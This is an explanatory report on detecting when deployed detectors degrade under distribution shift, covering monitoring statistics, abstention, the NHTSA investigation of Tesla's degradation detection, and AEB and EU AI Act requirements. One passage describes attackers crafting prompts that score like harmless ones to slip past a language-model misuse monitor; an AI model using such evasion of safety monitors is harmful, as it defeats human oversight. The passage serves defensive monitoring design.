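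### How long it takes to notice missed targets

If 1 input in 1,000 is a target, a developer who labels 1,000 random inputs a day finds about one target a day. The simplest test is to wait for 14 targets and raise an alarm if the detector missed at least seven. The chance of an alarm is 3.8% if the miss rate is still 25%, and 90% if it has risen to 63%. It takes about two weeks and 14,000 labels to notice that the detector has begun to miss most of its targets. If the service handles 100,000 inputs a day, the detector misses about 530 more targets in those two weeks than it would have at a 25% miss rate.

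That calculation assumes that no rise in the miss rate is acceptable. If the developer accepts a rise of 10 percentage points, the test has to show that the miss rate is above 35%, which takes about four weeks. Testing in rare conditions takes longer still. If a tenth of the pedestrians a car encounters are in fog, collecting 14 of those cases would take about 20 weeks of random labelling.

False alarms are much easier to track because nearly every randomly sampled input is benign. If benign scores rise by 0.5, false alarms in the daily sample increase from about 10 to 34, which is enough to notice in one day.

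The bet from the previous example needs about 11 targets on average, fewer than the fixed test, because it can stop early. But that figure assumes the miss rate had already risen when the betting began. After 30 ordinary days, the stake has typically shrunk to about 1/8,000 of its starting value, and winning it back takes around 39 days. Any test that averages over the whole time since release has a similar problem, because earlier good results dilute the recent misses.

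Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and warn as soon as any test does. This no longer limits the chance of ever giving a false warning, but it guarantees that the average time to a false warning is at least 1 ÷ δ, where δ is each test's false warning rate. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 labelled targets, or 20 days. To guarantee an average of 1,000 days, a test's stake has to reach 1,000 before it warns, and detecting the rise then takes up to about 23 days on average.

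Developers can detect a shift sooner by labelling inputs that scored just below the threshold, where missed targets are more common than at lower scores. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 inputs a day that scored between 1 and the threshold of 2.326. They would find about 1.5 missed targets a day before the shift and about 3 after it, so a week is enough to see the difference. If confirmed alarms fell at the same time, that would show that targets had become harder to detect and not just more common. However, this sample leaves out targets that score below 1, which make up 16% of all targets after the shift.

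### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Another way to save labels is to have a second model label most of the inputs. Its labels will contain mistakes, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct for them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error by predicted labels, on unlabelled inputs + (true error − error by predicted labels), on labelled inputs

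Suppose the detector is wrong on 12% of 1,000 recent inputs, judged by the second model's labels. On another 100 inputs with true labels, the detector is wrong on 14%, but the second model's labels would have put the error at 10%. Those labels understate the error by 4 points, so we add 4 points to the 12% and get a corrected estimate of 16%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, however inaccurate the second model is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. The limit on false warnings therefore doesn't depend on the second model's accuracy. A more accurate model makes the estimate more precise, so the warning comes earlier. The method also adjusts the weight of the predictions based on how well they matched the true labels in the last 60 steps.

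Zhang, Cai and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In an image task, they added increasing noise to the images. In a second task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The running error passed the limit only at step 280 because it includes the easier period.

| Task | Running error passes the limit | Warning with true labels only | Warning with predictions added |
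|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A stronger labelling model helped more. With GPT-4.1, the warning for the harder questions came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for the weakest model tested.

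These savings are useful but modest, and the delays would be longer in practice because the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false warning, with 20 percentage points of that assigned to the bound that uses the new data. According to an approximate formula in the same paper, reducing those 20 points to 2.5 would more than double the delay if the other settings stayed the same. A poor labelling model can even make the method slower than using the true labels alone, because the corrected estimate can vary over a wider range.

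The savings would probably be small when missed targets are very rare. If the second model mistakes 1% of benign inputs for targets, most of the misses it reports will be benign inputs that the detector classified correctly.

### Monitoring without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replaced labels after deployment with an error estimator, a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task, for example if most errors occur in one group of patients. Their estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error on tabular data, so they used them only to separate high-error inputs from low-error ones. They chose a cutoff for estimated error using labelled data, then used a confidence sequence to track the share of new inputs above it.

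The limit on false warnings depends on the assumption that the share of inputs wrongly placed in the high-error group does not increase after release. Reported violations were small in realistic settings, but a developer without labels can't check whether the assumption holds for a new shift.

The J.P. Morgan team tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They counted a shift as harmful if Podkopaev and Ramdas's test produced a warning when given the true errors. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its warnings were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when given the predicted errors directly, detected 67%, and 41% of its warnings were false. The 83% therefore measures agreement with the test run on true errors, which can itself miss harmful shifts.

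Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model in each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its warnings were false. They set the tolerance at zero, so some of the missed shifts may have been very small. Still, a developer who received no warning could not conclude that the model was working.

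Disagreement tests need far fewer inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new classifiers to perform as well as the deployed one on the original data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new inputs. If the original data determine the right answers for the new inputs, the new classifiers will rarely be able to disagree with it. If they can disagree much more often than on fresh inputs from the original source, then models that perform equally well on the original data give different answers on the new inputs, and there is little reason to trust the deployed one.

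The test gives each disagreement a weight of 1 ÷ (number of new inputs + 1), so that the original task takes priority: all the disagreements together count for less than one correct answer on the original data. The procedure is also repeated 100 times on original data to measure how much disagreement is normal. With the false warning rate set at 5%, the test detected a change of hospital from ten tissue images in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best alternative. With ten heart patients from a different health system, it detected the shift in 24% of trials, while a variant that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are detected it in 45%.

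All three shifts in the main experiments lowered accuracy, so the results don't show how often a harmless shift would set off the test. Under the accompanying theorem, enough disagreement proves that the inputs have changed, but not that the change is harmful. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different formula for training the classifiers to disagree, but with only two classes, such as target and benign, it is equivalent to the old one. Small batches are also a problem when targets are rare. If 1 input in 1,000 is a target, a batch of ten has about a 1% chance of containing one, so the test would mostly measure changes in benign inputs.

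A warning system assumes the detector is sound until there is evidence against it. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin. Its method returns "suitable" only if there is enough evidence against that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. It estimates accuracy without labels by using 12 measures of the classifier's output, such as its confidence, to predict the chance that each answer is correct. This method suits an adequacy requirement better because too few inputs lead to "inconclusive", whereas a warning system would give no warning, which could be mistaken for a sign that the detector is sound.

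The filter was tested with a margin of zero on satellite images from different years and regions. It never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 trials where accuracy had fallen by at least 3 points. These trials reused the same 46 groups of images in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 8,400 separate shifts. The limit on wrong approvals also fails if the predicted chances are too optimistic on the new data. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. If the filter predicts 85% accuracy but accuracy on the sample is 81%, a margin of 5 points shrinks to 1. They say the method doesn't cover changes in how common each class is or users who try to fool it.

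### Larger windows and slower warnings

Most label-free tests can run only after a batch, or window, of inputs has been collected. Almansour and Tonguz compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs, using eight tests from two free software packages. The tests generally detected the change more often with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 photographs, while a test based on the Hellinger distance detected few changes with small windows. Almansour and Tonguz also timed each test, but they left out the time needed to collect the photographs, which depends on the application.

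That time can matter more than the calculation. Suppose a drone takes a photograph every two seconds, and a test detects a shift in 50% of windows of 16 photographs and 95% of windows of 64. If results are independent and the shift begins with a new window, detection takes an average of 32 photographs (about a minute) with the smaller windows and 67 (more than two minutes) with the larger ones. But with a 5% false warning rate per window, the smaller windows also give between five and six false warnings an hour, compared with one or two for the larger ones. Developers therefore need to compare the delays of different window sizes at the same number of false warnings per hour. The study's detection rate counts only shifted windows, so it can't be used for this comparison.

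### A shift that label-free tests can't detect

Suppose a misuse monitor receives 100,000 prompts a day and catches 75 of the 100 that are targets. The company then bans another kind of request. Users already send 60 of these a day, and the monitor gives them all low scores. It now misses 85 of 160 targets, so its miss rate has risen from 25% to 53%. This is a pure concept shift, which does not change the prompts, activations or scores, so an error estimator trained under the old rule predicts the same errors and a disagreement test finds the same amount of disagreement.

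The developers of these tests generally say the tests are meant for changes in the inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues state that this is the only type of shift anyone can identify without labels. But a change in the inputs can defeat the tests too. Suppose attackers learn to write prompts that score just like harmless ones, so that the mean target score falls from 3 to 0. The detection rate drops from 75% to 1%, but alarms fall only from 1,074 to 1,000 a day. Fewer prompts now score close to the threshold, so an estimator that treats such scores as a sign of error would report a slight improvement. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption can still hold in this case, because it guards against false warnings, not missed ones.

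Label-free tests are therefore most useful as an early signal to collect labels. A developer who relies on them alone assumes that the detector will become less confident when it starts to fail.

### Inserting known targets

A developer can insert rare targets into live data instead of searching for them. Airports test luggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then records whether the screener reports it. The operator of a misuse monitor could send known attack prompts through the live system, and a carmaker could add pictures of pedestrians to current camera images.

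With 100 inserted targets a day, the developer collects the 14 needed for the simple test in less than three and a half hours instead of two weeks. The labels cost almost nothing, and the developer can insert as many targets as needed into rare conditions such as fog. The developer can then quickly notice a dirty camera, a faulty software update or a language model whose activations no longer suit its probe.

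Inserted targets measure only how well the detector finds similar targets. If attackers change their style and the developer keeps inserting old attacks, the detector may still catch 75% of the inserted attacks while missing 63% of the real ones. Insertion can also leave traces, such as an unnatural edge around a pasted pedestrian, that make a target easier or harder to find than a real one. In a hospital, a fictitious patient with sepsis could send nurses to an empty bed, so the test would have to run without alerting staff.

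The two kinds of label complement each other because inserted targets show within hours that the system no longer finds targets it used to find. Labelling a random sample takes weeks, but it can show that the real targets have changed. Developers can keep the inserted targets closer to the real ones by regularly adding newly confirmed targets, including missed ones that users or victims report, and by paying testers to invent new attacks.

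## Recognising inputs the detector cannot judge and handing over in time

Monitoring after release can take weeks to show that a detector has got worse, which is too slow to protect a pedestrian in fog today. A system can also abstain, which means declining to judge a particular input. A second score, the trust score, estimates how likely the detector is to be right about that input. If the trust score falls below a cutoff, the system passes the case to a person or takes a safe default action. For example, a hospital could ask a nurse to examine the patient, and a car could slow down and tell the driver to take over. The cascades described earlier, which send uncertain prompts to a larger language model, are also a form of abstention.

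### Coverage and error on accepted cases

Two figures describe how well abstention works:

- Coverage = accepted inputs ÷ all inputs
- Error on accepted cases = wrong decisions on accepted inputs ÷ accepted inputs

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 road scenes. It misjudges 2% of the 900 clear scenes and 30% of the 100 foggy ones. The table compares three cutoffs, assuming the trust score separates foggy scenes from clear ones but doesn't predict which scenes within each group the detector will get wrong.

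| Cutoff | Clear scenes accepted | Foggy scenes accepted | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 100% | 48 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 850 | 20 | 87% | 23 | 2.6% |
| Strict | 650 | 10 | 66% | 16 | 2.4% |

The moderate cutoff avoids 25 errors by handing over 130 scenes. The strict cutoff hands over another 210 scenes but avoids only seven more errors, because almost all of the additional scenes are clear ones that the detector judges well.

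Abstention helps only if whoever takes over does better than the detector on the cases handed over. If a person gets 10% of the 130 scenes wrong, the total is 36 errors, compared with 48 without abstention. If the person gets 20% wrong, the total is 49, slightly worse than without abstention. The person also needs time to look at every case. A chat service that receives 100,000 prompts a day and has 87% coverage would need people to review 13,000 of them.

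A developer can meet almost any limit on errors among accepted inputs by accepting very few inputs, so the requirement also needs a minimum coverage for each operating condition. At the moderate cutoff, coverage is 87% overall but only 20% in fog. When targets are rare, the requirement should limit misses and false alarms separately, because missed targets barely affect the overall error.

### The trust score is also a detector

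A trust score is meant to flag the inputs that the first detector gets wrong. At the moderate cutoff, it flags 25 of 48 errors, a detection rate of 52%, but it also hands over 105 of the 952 scenes that the detector would have judged correctly, a false alarm rate of 11%. A distribution shift can change both rates.

Suppose dust replaces the fog, and the detector is wrong on 30% of dusty scenes, as it was on foggy ones. The developer had no dusty scenes when building the trust score, so the system hands over only 10 of the 100 dusty scenes, compared with 80 of the 100 foggy ones. The error rate on accepted cases rises from 2.6% to 4.7%, although the rise in coverage from 87% to 94% would look like an improvement on its own.

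Many trust scores measure how unusual a single input looks. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, list four common signals of this kind: softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and outliers in feature space. Softmax confidence is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class. The classifier first computes a raw score for each class, then converts these scores into probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 5 and 1, the confidence is 98.2%. It is also 98.2% with raw scores of 15 and 11, because only the difference between them matters. The energy score takes their size into account:

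energy = −log(e^(first raw score) + e^(second raw score))

This gives −5.02 in the first case and −15.02 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger raw scores, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. ODIN alters the input slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar inputs. Feature-space methods use the input's distance from the training examples.

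As explained in the first section, a classifier can be confident about an object it has never seen, and it can also classify an unusual input correctly. How a change looks is also a poor guide to how it affects a detector. Becker and colleagues damaged photographs in various ways and found that whether two kinds of damage belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, barely predicted whether they affected the detector similarly (AUC about 0.55).

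### Estimating error rates from one image

Becker and colleagues therefore estimate the effect on the detector directly. Their method, Detector Operating Behavior Inference (DOBI), predicts from one unlabelled image how the detector's error rates vary with its threshold under the current conditions. The developer prepares it in three steps:

1. Damage labelled photographs in known ways, such as with blur, noise or artificial fog, and run the unchanged detector on them.
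2. For each kind of damage, record the detection rate, the precision and the number of false alarms per image at every threshold.
3. Train a small network to predict these curves from the detector's internal features for a single photograph.

One image can't reveal a detection rate by itself, but it can show that the camera's view is blurred, and the developer has already measured how the detector performs on blurred images. If the evidence is ambiguous, the best prediction is a weighted average:

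predicted curve = Σ P(condition | image) × curve for that condition

Suppose an image is 80% likely to be blurred and 20% likely to be noisy. If the detector finds 50% of the people in blurred images and 30% in noisy ones at a given threshold, the predicted detection rate is 46%.

The main experiment used YOLOv10-Nano, a small object detector, to detect people in everyday photographs that were either undamaged or had one of 17 kinds of damage. DOBI's predicted curves of precision against detection rate had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a single curve averaged over all conditions. Becker and colleagues then used the predicted curves to choose thresholds. The last column shows F1 averaged over the 18 conditions.

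| Threshold | Detection rate | Precision | False alarms per image | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on undamaged images | 51.2% | 88.8% | 0.148 | 0.641 |
| One compromise for all conditions | 55.6% | 81.7% | 0.285 | 0.654 |
| Chosen by DOBI for each image | 56.6% | 79.9% | 0.327 | 0.660 |
| Best for each condition, using test labels | 56.5% | 80.0% | 0.324 | 0.662 |

DOBI came close to the best possible result, but the single compromise threshold, which needs no monitor, achieved about two thirds of DOBI's gain in F1 over the first threshold. DOBI also more than doubled the false alarms, because the goal was to maximise F1.

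The same predictions can be used to set thresholds when the requirement is a limit on false alarms. With a limit of 0.1 per image, thresholds based on the raw predictions led to more false alarms than allowed in 10.3 of the 18 conditions on average. When Becker and colleagues added a safety margin based on validation data, the thresholds met the limit in every condition. The detector then found 46.2% of people, compared with 43.8% for a cautious fixed threshold. But when they repeated this on two larger detectors with a limit of 0.2, the thresholds broke the limit in 4.3 and 5.7 conditions on average.

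A predicted curve could also help the system decide when to hand over. On heavily pixelated photographs, even the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.86 on undamaged ones. If no threshold on the predicted curve meets the requirement, the system should abstain. Becker and colleagues tested DOBI for choosing thresholds rather than for abstention, so there is no measured rate of correct handovers.

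More seriously, DOBI can fail on unfamiliar conditions. Becker and colleagues left one kind of damage out of training at a time, then measured the error of the predicted curves on the omitted kind.

| Damage left out | DOBI, when included in training | DOBI, when left out | Average curve, when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Fog | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.181 |
| Glass blur | 0.051 | 0.161 | 0.099 |

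Glass blur makes an image look as if it were seen through frosted glass. When it was missing from training, DOBI predicted the detector's performance less accurately than the average curve did, even though the training data included other kinds of blur. Each result for a type of damage left out of training comes from a single run, but the results show that a developer can't assume DOBI will recognise every new condition.

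In tests on real road photographs, DOBI's curves for vehicles and for people were more accurate than the average curve, although the average curve was better for people in cities at night. Choosing thresholds with DOBI raised F1 by only 0.005 to 0.006. Only 143 of the almost 80,000 labelled images are foggy, too few to test the method in real fog.

### Tesla's degradation detection

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a trust score in cars already on the road, the "degradation detection" system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it developed the degradation detection system. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving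 feature* (2026) describes the system's purpose as recognising impaired visibility and warning drivers to take control. It should therefore alert the driver in time when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view too much.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation began in October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

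By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

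In those crashes, the driving system and the system meant to catch its failures therefore failed together. A trust score is useful only if it works when the detector fails, which is harder to achieve if both depend on the same dazzled camera.

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. A detection rate can't be calculated from these crashes alone, because they don't include the drives on which the system warned the driver in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

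On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six recent incidents for review. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail.

### Why a correct alert can come too late

At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres every second. If a stationary vehicle blocks the road, the distance needed to stop after an alert is

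speed × time until the driver brakes + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

For hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 60 metres. The first term depends on how long the driver takes to notice the alert, look up, understand the situation and brake. The table uses three illustrative times.

| Time until the driver brakes | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Warning needed before impact |
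|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 58 m | 118 m | 4.1 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 145 m | 206 m | 7.1 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 291 m | 351 m | 12.1 seconds |

An alert one second before impact is useless to all three drivers. With an alert three seconds before impact, the fastest driver still hits the obstacle at about 47 mph. A test that measured only whether the system had raised an alert would count both alerts as correct.

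The requirement should therefore count an alert as a detection only if it comes early enough. Suppose a system alerts the driver in 95 of 100 encounters with dense fog, but only 60 of those alerts come at least seven seconds before the car reaches a hazard. Its detection rate is 95% without a time limit and 60% with one.

The system also can't wait to alert the driver until it detects the obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 80 metres, a driver who takes two seconds to start braking can stop within that distance only at speeds up to about 50 mph, and one who takes five seconds only up to about 30 mph. The fog itself has to trigger the alert, and the car may need to slow down before the driver takes over.

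Collecting more evidence before giving an alert also takes time. Averaging DOBI's predictions over 32 separate images from the same condition reduced their error from 0.053 to 0.044. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs just over a second to collect 32, and a car at 65 mph travels 31 metres in that time. Averaging successive pictures would probably reduce the error less, because they are very similar.

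### What NHTSA asked and where the case stands

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for many of the figures needed to judge the system. For each relevant condition, it asked how much time passes between:

- a visibility problem coming into view and the system recognising it
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the first detection of the problem and an alert to the driver
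- the alert and disengagement

NHTSA also asked how many correct and incorrect decisions two versions of the system's classifier made, what thresholds they used, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test data contained. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate detection and false alarm rates, but the rates would only describe performance on data Tesla chose.

Another question is whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility caused more missed detections. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA had received about 300 complaints when it opened a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 2022. The agency closed that investigation after complaints fell sharply, finding a low demonstrated safety risk.

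In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could take longer to notice a silent alert, so the change might have left less time for a handover.

Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when needed. An attentive driver can often see fog or glare without an alert, so a missed alert doesn't by itself explain a crash. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update to degradation detection or which cars had it.

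NHTSA is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla to explain public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". If a driver believes such a statement, the handover is likely to take longer.

Tesla also monitors the driver with a cabin camera. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports, citing the owner's manual, that this monitoring doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses in the same low sun that dazzles the road cameras, so glare could weaken both safeguards at once.

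NHTSA gave Tesla until August 12, 2026 to reply. Digital Trends, writing after an unrelated crash on October 13, still described the case as an engineering analysis and listed no resulting recall. NHTSA has raised concerns about the system but has not concluded that it is defective.

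## What laws and engineering standards require

US safety standards don't specify how often a car must recognise fog or glare, so NHTSA is investigating Tesla on the looser question of whether its system is defective. Where laws and standards do set a performance level for a detector, they do so in four main ways.

| Form | Who sets the level | What it covers after a shift | Evidence it accepts |
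|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests, as in the US braking rule for cars | Regulator | Only the tested conditions | Track tests |
| Comparison with a reference, such as clinicians | Trial designers, often with a regulator | Cases like those in the trial | A trial showing that any loss is within a margin |
| "Appropriate" level, as in the EU AI Act | Provider | The system's whole life cycle | The provider's tests and records |
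| Accepted risk with monitoring, as in ISO 21448 | Company | Known conditions and newly discovered ones | Tests, a safety argument and data from use |

### Fixed tests in named conditions

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically when they are about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. Congress ordered a rule on crash avoidance in 2021, and NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year (cited in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

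eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as in force in August 2026, requires the car to warn the driver and then brake in time to avoid touching the target. If the driver does nothing, the car must avoid a stopped vehicle at any speed from 6 to 50 mph. If the driver brakes moderately after the warning, the tests go up to 62 mph. The pedestrian tests use mannequins.

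| Pedestrian test | Highest speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right | 37 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult crosses from the left, faster | 37 mph | Day |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | 31 mph | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 34 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead of the car | 40 mph | Day and dark |

Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams.

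These tests leave little time for detection. The adult mannequin crossing from the right starts 4 metres from the car's path and moves at 3 mph, so it begins to move about 2.9 seconds before impact. At 37 mph, a car that decelerates at 7 metres per second squared has to start braking 1.2 seconds before impact, which leaves about 1.7 seconds to detect the pedestrian. In the child test, the parked cars hide the mannequin for longer, which leaves less than a second.

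The rule allows no contact with the mannequin but doesn't set the number of runs per test. The pedestrian tests and lighting conditions make 12 combinations, counting both positions of the adult crossing from the right. If a tester runs each combination once, a car that avoids the mannequin in 90% of runs has a 28% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance, it must avoid the mannequin in 99.6% of runs. A single set of passes is therefore weak evidence that a car is reliable, but a carmaker that wants to be sure of passing needs a nearly perfect car. Testers may also choose any speed within the range, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test.

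The tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Testers use a dry, clean track and clean sensors, and they don't test in rain, in fog, or with the car facing a low sun. The main conditions in the Tesla investigation are among those excluded. Daytime tests require at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, so there are no tests under ordinary street lighting.

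The false alarm tests have only two scenes, both in daylight at 50 mph. In one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two stationary cars. The braking system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from drivers of heavy trucks, which this rule doesn't cover, that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends triggered braking. A car with both faults could still pass because neither scene tests for them.

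For shifts after sale, the rule requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including any loss of performance caused solely by a blocked sensor. If it detects one, it must show the driver a warning light. This would cover mud on the camera, but probably not a working camera whose detector fails to recognise people in unfamiliar clothing.

NHTSA has changed the rule only slightly since 2024. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amends the rule to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delays the effective date of those amendments.

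Large carmakers have to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule from September 1, 2029, and small ones a year later. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency proposed on November 24, 2026, to move both dates back by two years. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the proposal by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a car detects a malfunction and warns the driver.

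Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the original rule gave carmakers more than five years and 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The 90% figure doesn't show that those cars could pass the rule's tests, which NHTSA doubts. But the test results NHTSA describes could also justify a narrower delay that kept the 2029 date for daylight tests at lower speeds.

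Carmakers object to more than the rule's date. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. According to Harris and colleagues, the group's president said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The worry about frustrated drivers has some basis. A carmaker can reduce misses by lowering the detection threshold, but this causes more false alarms, and testing only two false alarm scenes would reveal little of that harm. NHTSA is now asking for data on unexpected braking.

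The most damaging criticism of this rule, for learned detectors, is that a car can pass every test and still fail in the rain. Supporters can answer that outsiders can repeat the tests and that the carmaker doesn't choose the conditions. The regulator can also add conditions, though the rule's history suggests that doing so could take many years.

### No worse than a reference

A second approach compares the detector with whatever people use now. The reference could be clinicians working without software, or an earlier device. In a non-inferiority trial, the designers choose a margin δ in advance, the largest loss they will accept. The new detector passes if

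lower confidence bound on (its detection rate − reference detection rate) > −δ

Suppose nurses without software find 60% of sepsis cases in time, and an existing device finds 80%. With a margin of 20 points, a new device could be accepted even if it were no better than having no device. With a margin of 5 points, it must keep at least three quarters of the existing device's benefit. The table uses the 5-point margin and assumes the two devices monitor separate groups of patients.

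| Sepsis cases in each group | Existing device | New device | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 78% | −13 to +9 | Not shown |
| 1,345 | 80% | 78.5% | −4.6 to +1.6 | Yes |
| 1,345 | 80% | 77.5% | −5.6 to +0.6 | Not shown |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in any of the three trials, so that result alone does not show that a new detector is as good as the old one. With 1,345 cases in each group, a detector that is as good as the existing one has a 90% chance of passing. With a 10-point margin, about 340 cases per group would be enough. False alarms need a separate comparison, because a manufacturer could otherwise meet the margin by lowering the detection threshold.

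US law applies a looser version of this idea to many medical devices. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This doesn't always require a formal non-inferiority trial.

A requirement to perform about as well as a reference device, unlike a fixed performance level, becomes easier to meet when shift makes the reference worse. If a new virus makes sepsis harder to recognise, so that the existing device's detection rate falls from 80% to 60% and the new device's falls to 58%, the new device could still be non-inferior while missing 42% of cases. The comparison is reasonable for choosing between the two devices, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether either is adequate.

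Performance can also decline over time if each new device is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose each device's detection rate is 4 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, and each passes a trial large enough to show that the loss is below 5 points. After five generations, detection has fallen from 80% to 60%, and the device provides no benefit. A regulator can prevent this by requiring every generation to be compared with the original device, or by adding a fixed minimum detection rate.

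Clinicians are harder to keep as a reference for comparison. After a hospital has used a detector for a year, its nurses may have come to rely on the alarms, so a new trial would need nurses elsewhere who still work without it. But a comparison with clinicians shows whether patients would be better off with or without the software, which a fixed performance level does not.

### A level the provider declares

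Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. The article doesn't specify numerical levels. The provider, meaning the company that sells the system under its name, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

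High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. They also include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules, so Article 15 doesn't directly cover their pedestrian detectors.

The Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The level of performance that counts as appropriate can therefore rise as detectors improve, without a new law. But where no available detector handles a particular shift well, this requirement gives providers little reason to do better.

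Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties concrete. If the European Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the burden of proof then moves to the authorities, who would have to show that the system does not meet those requirements.

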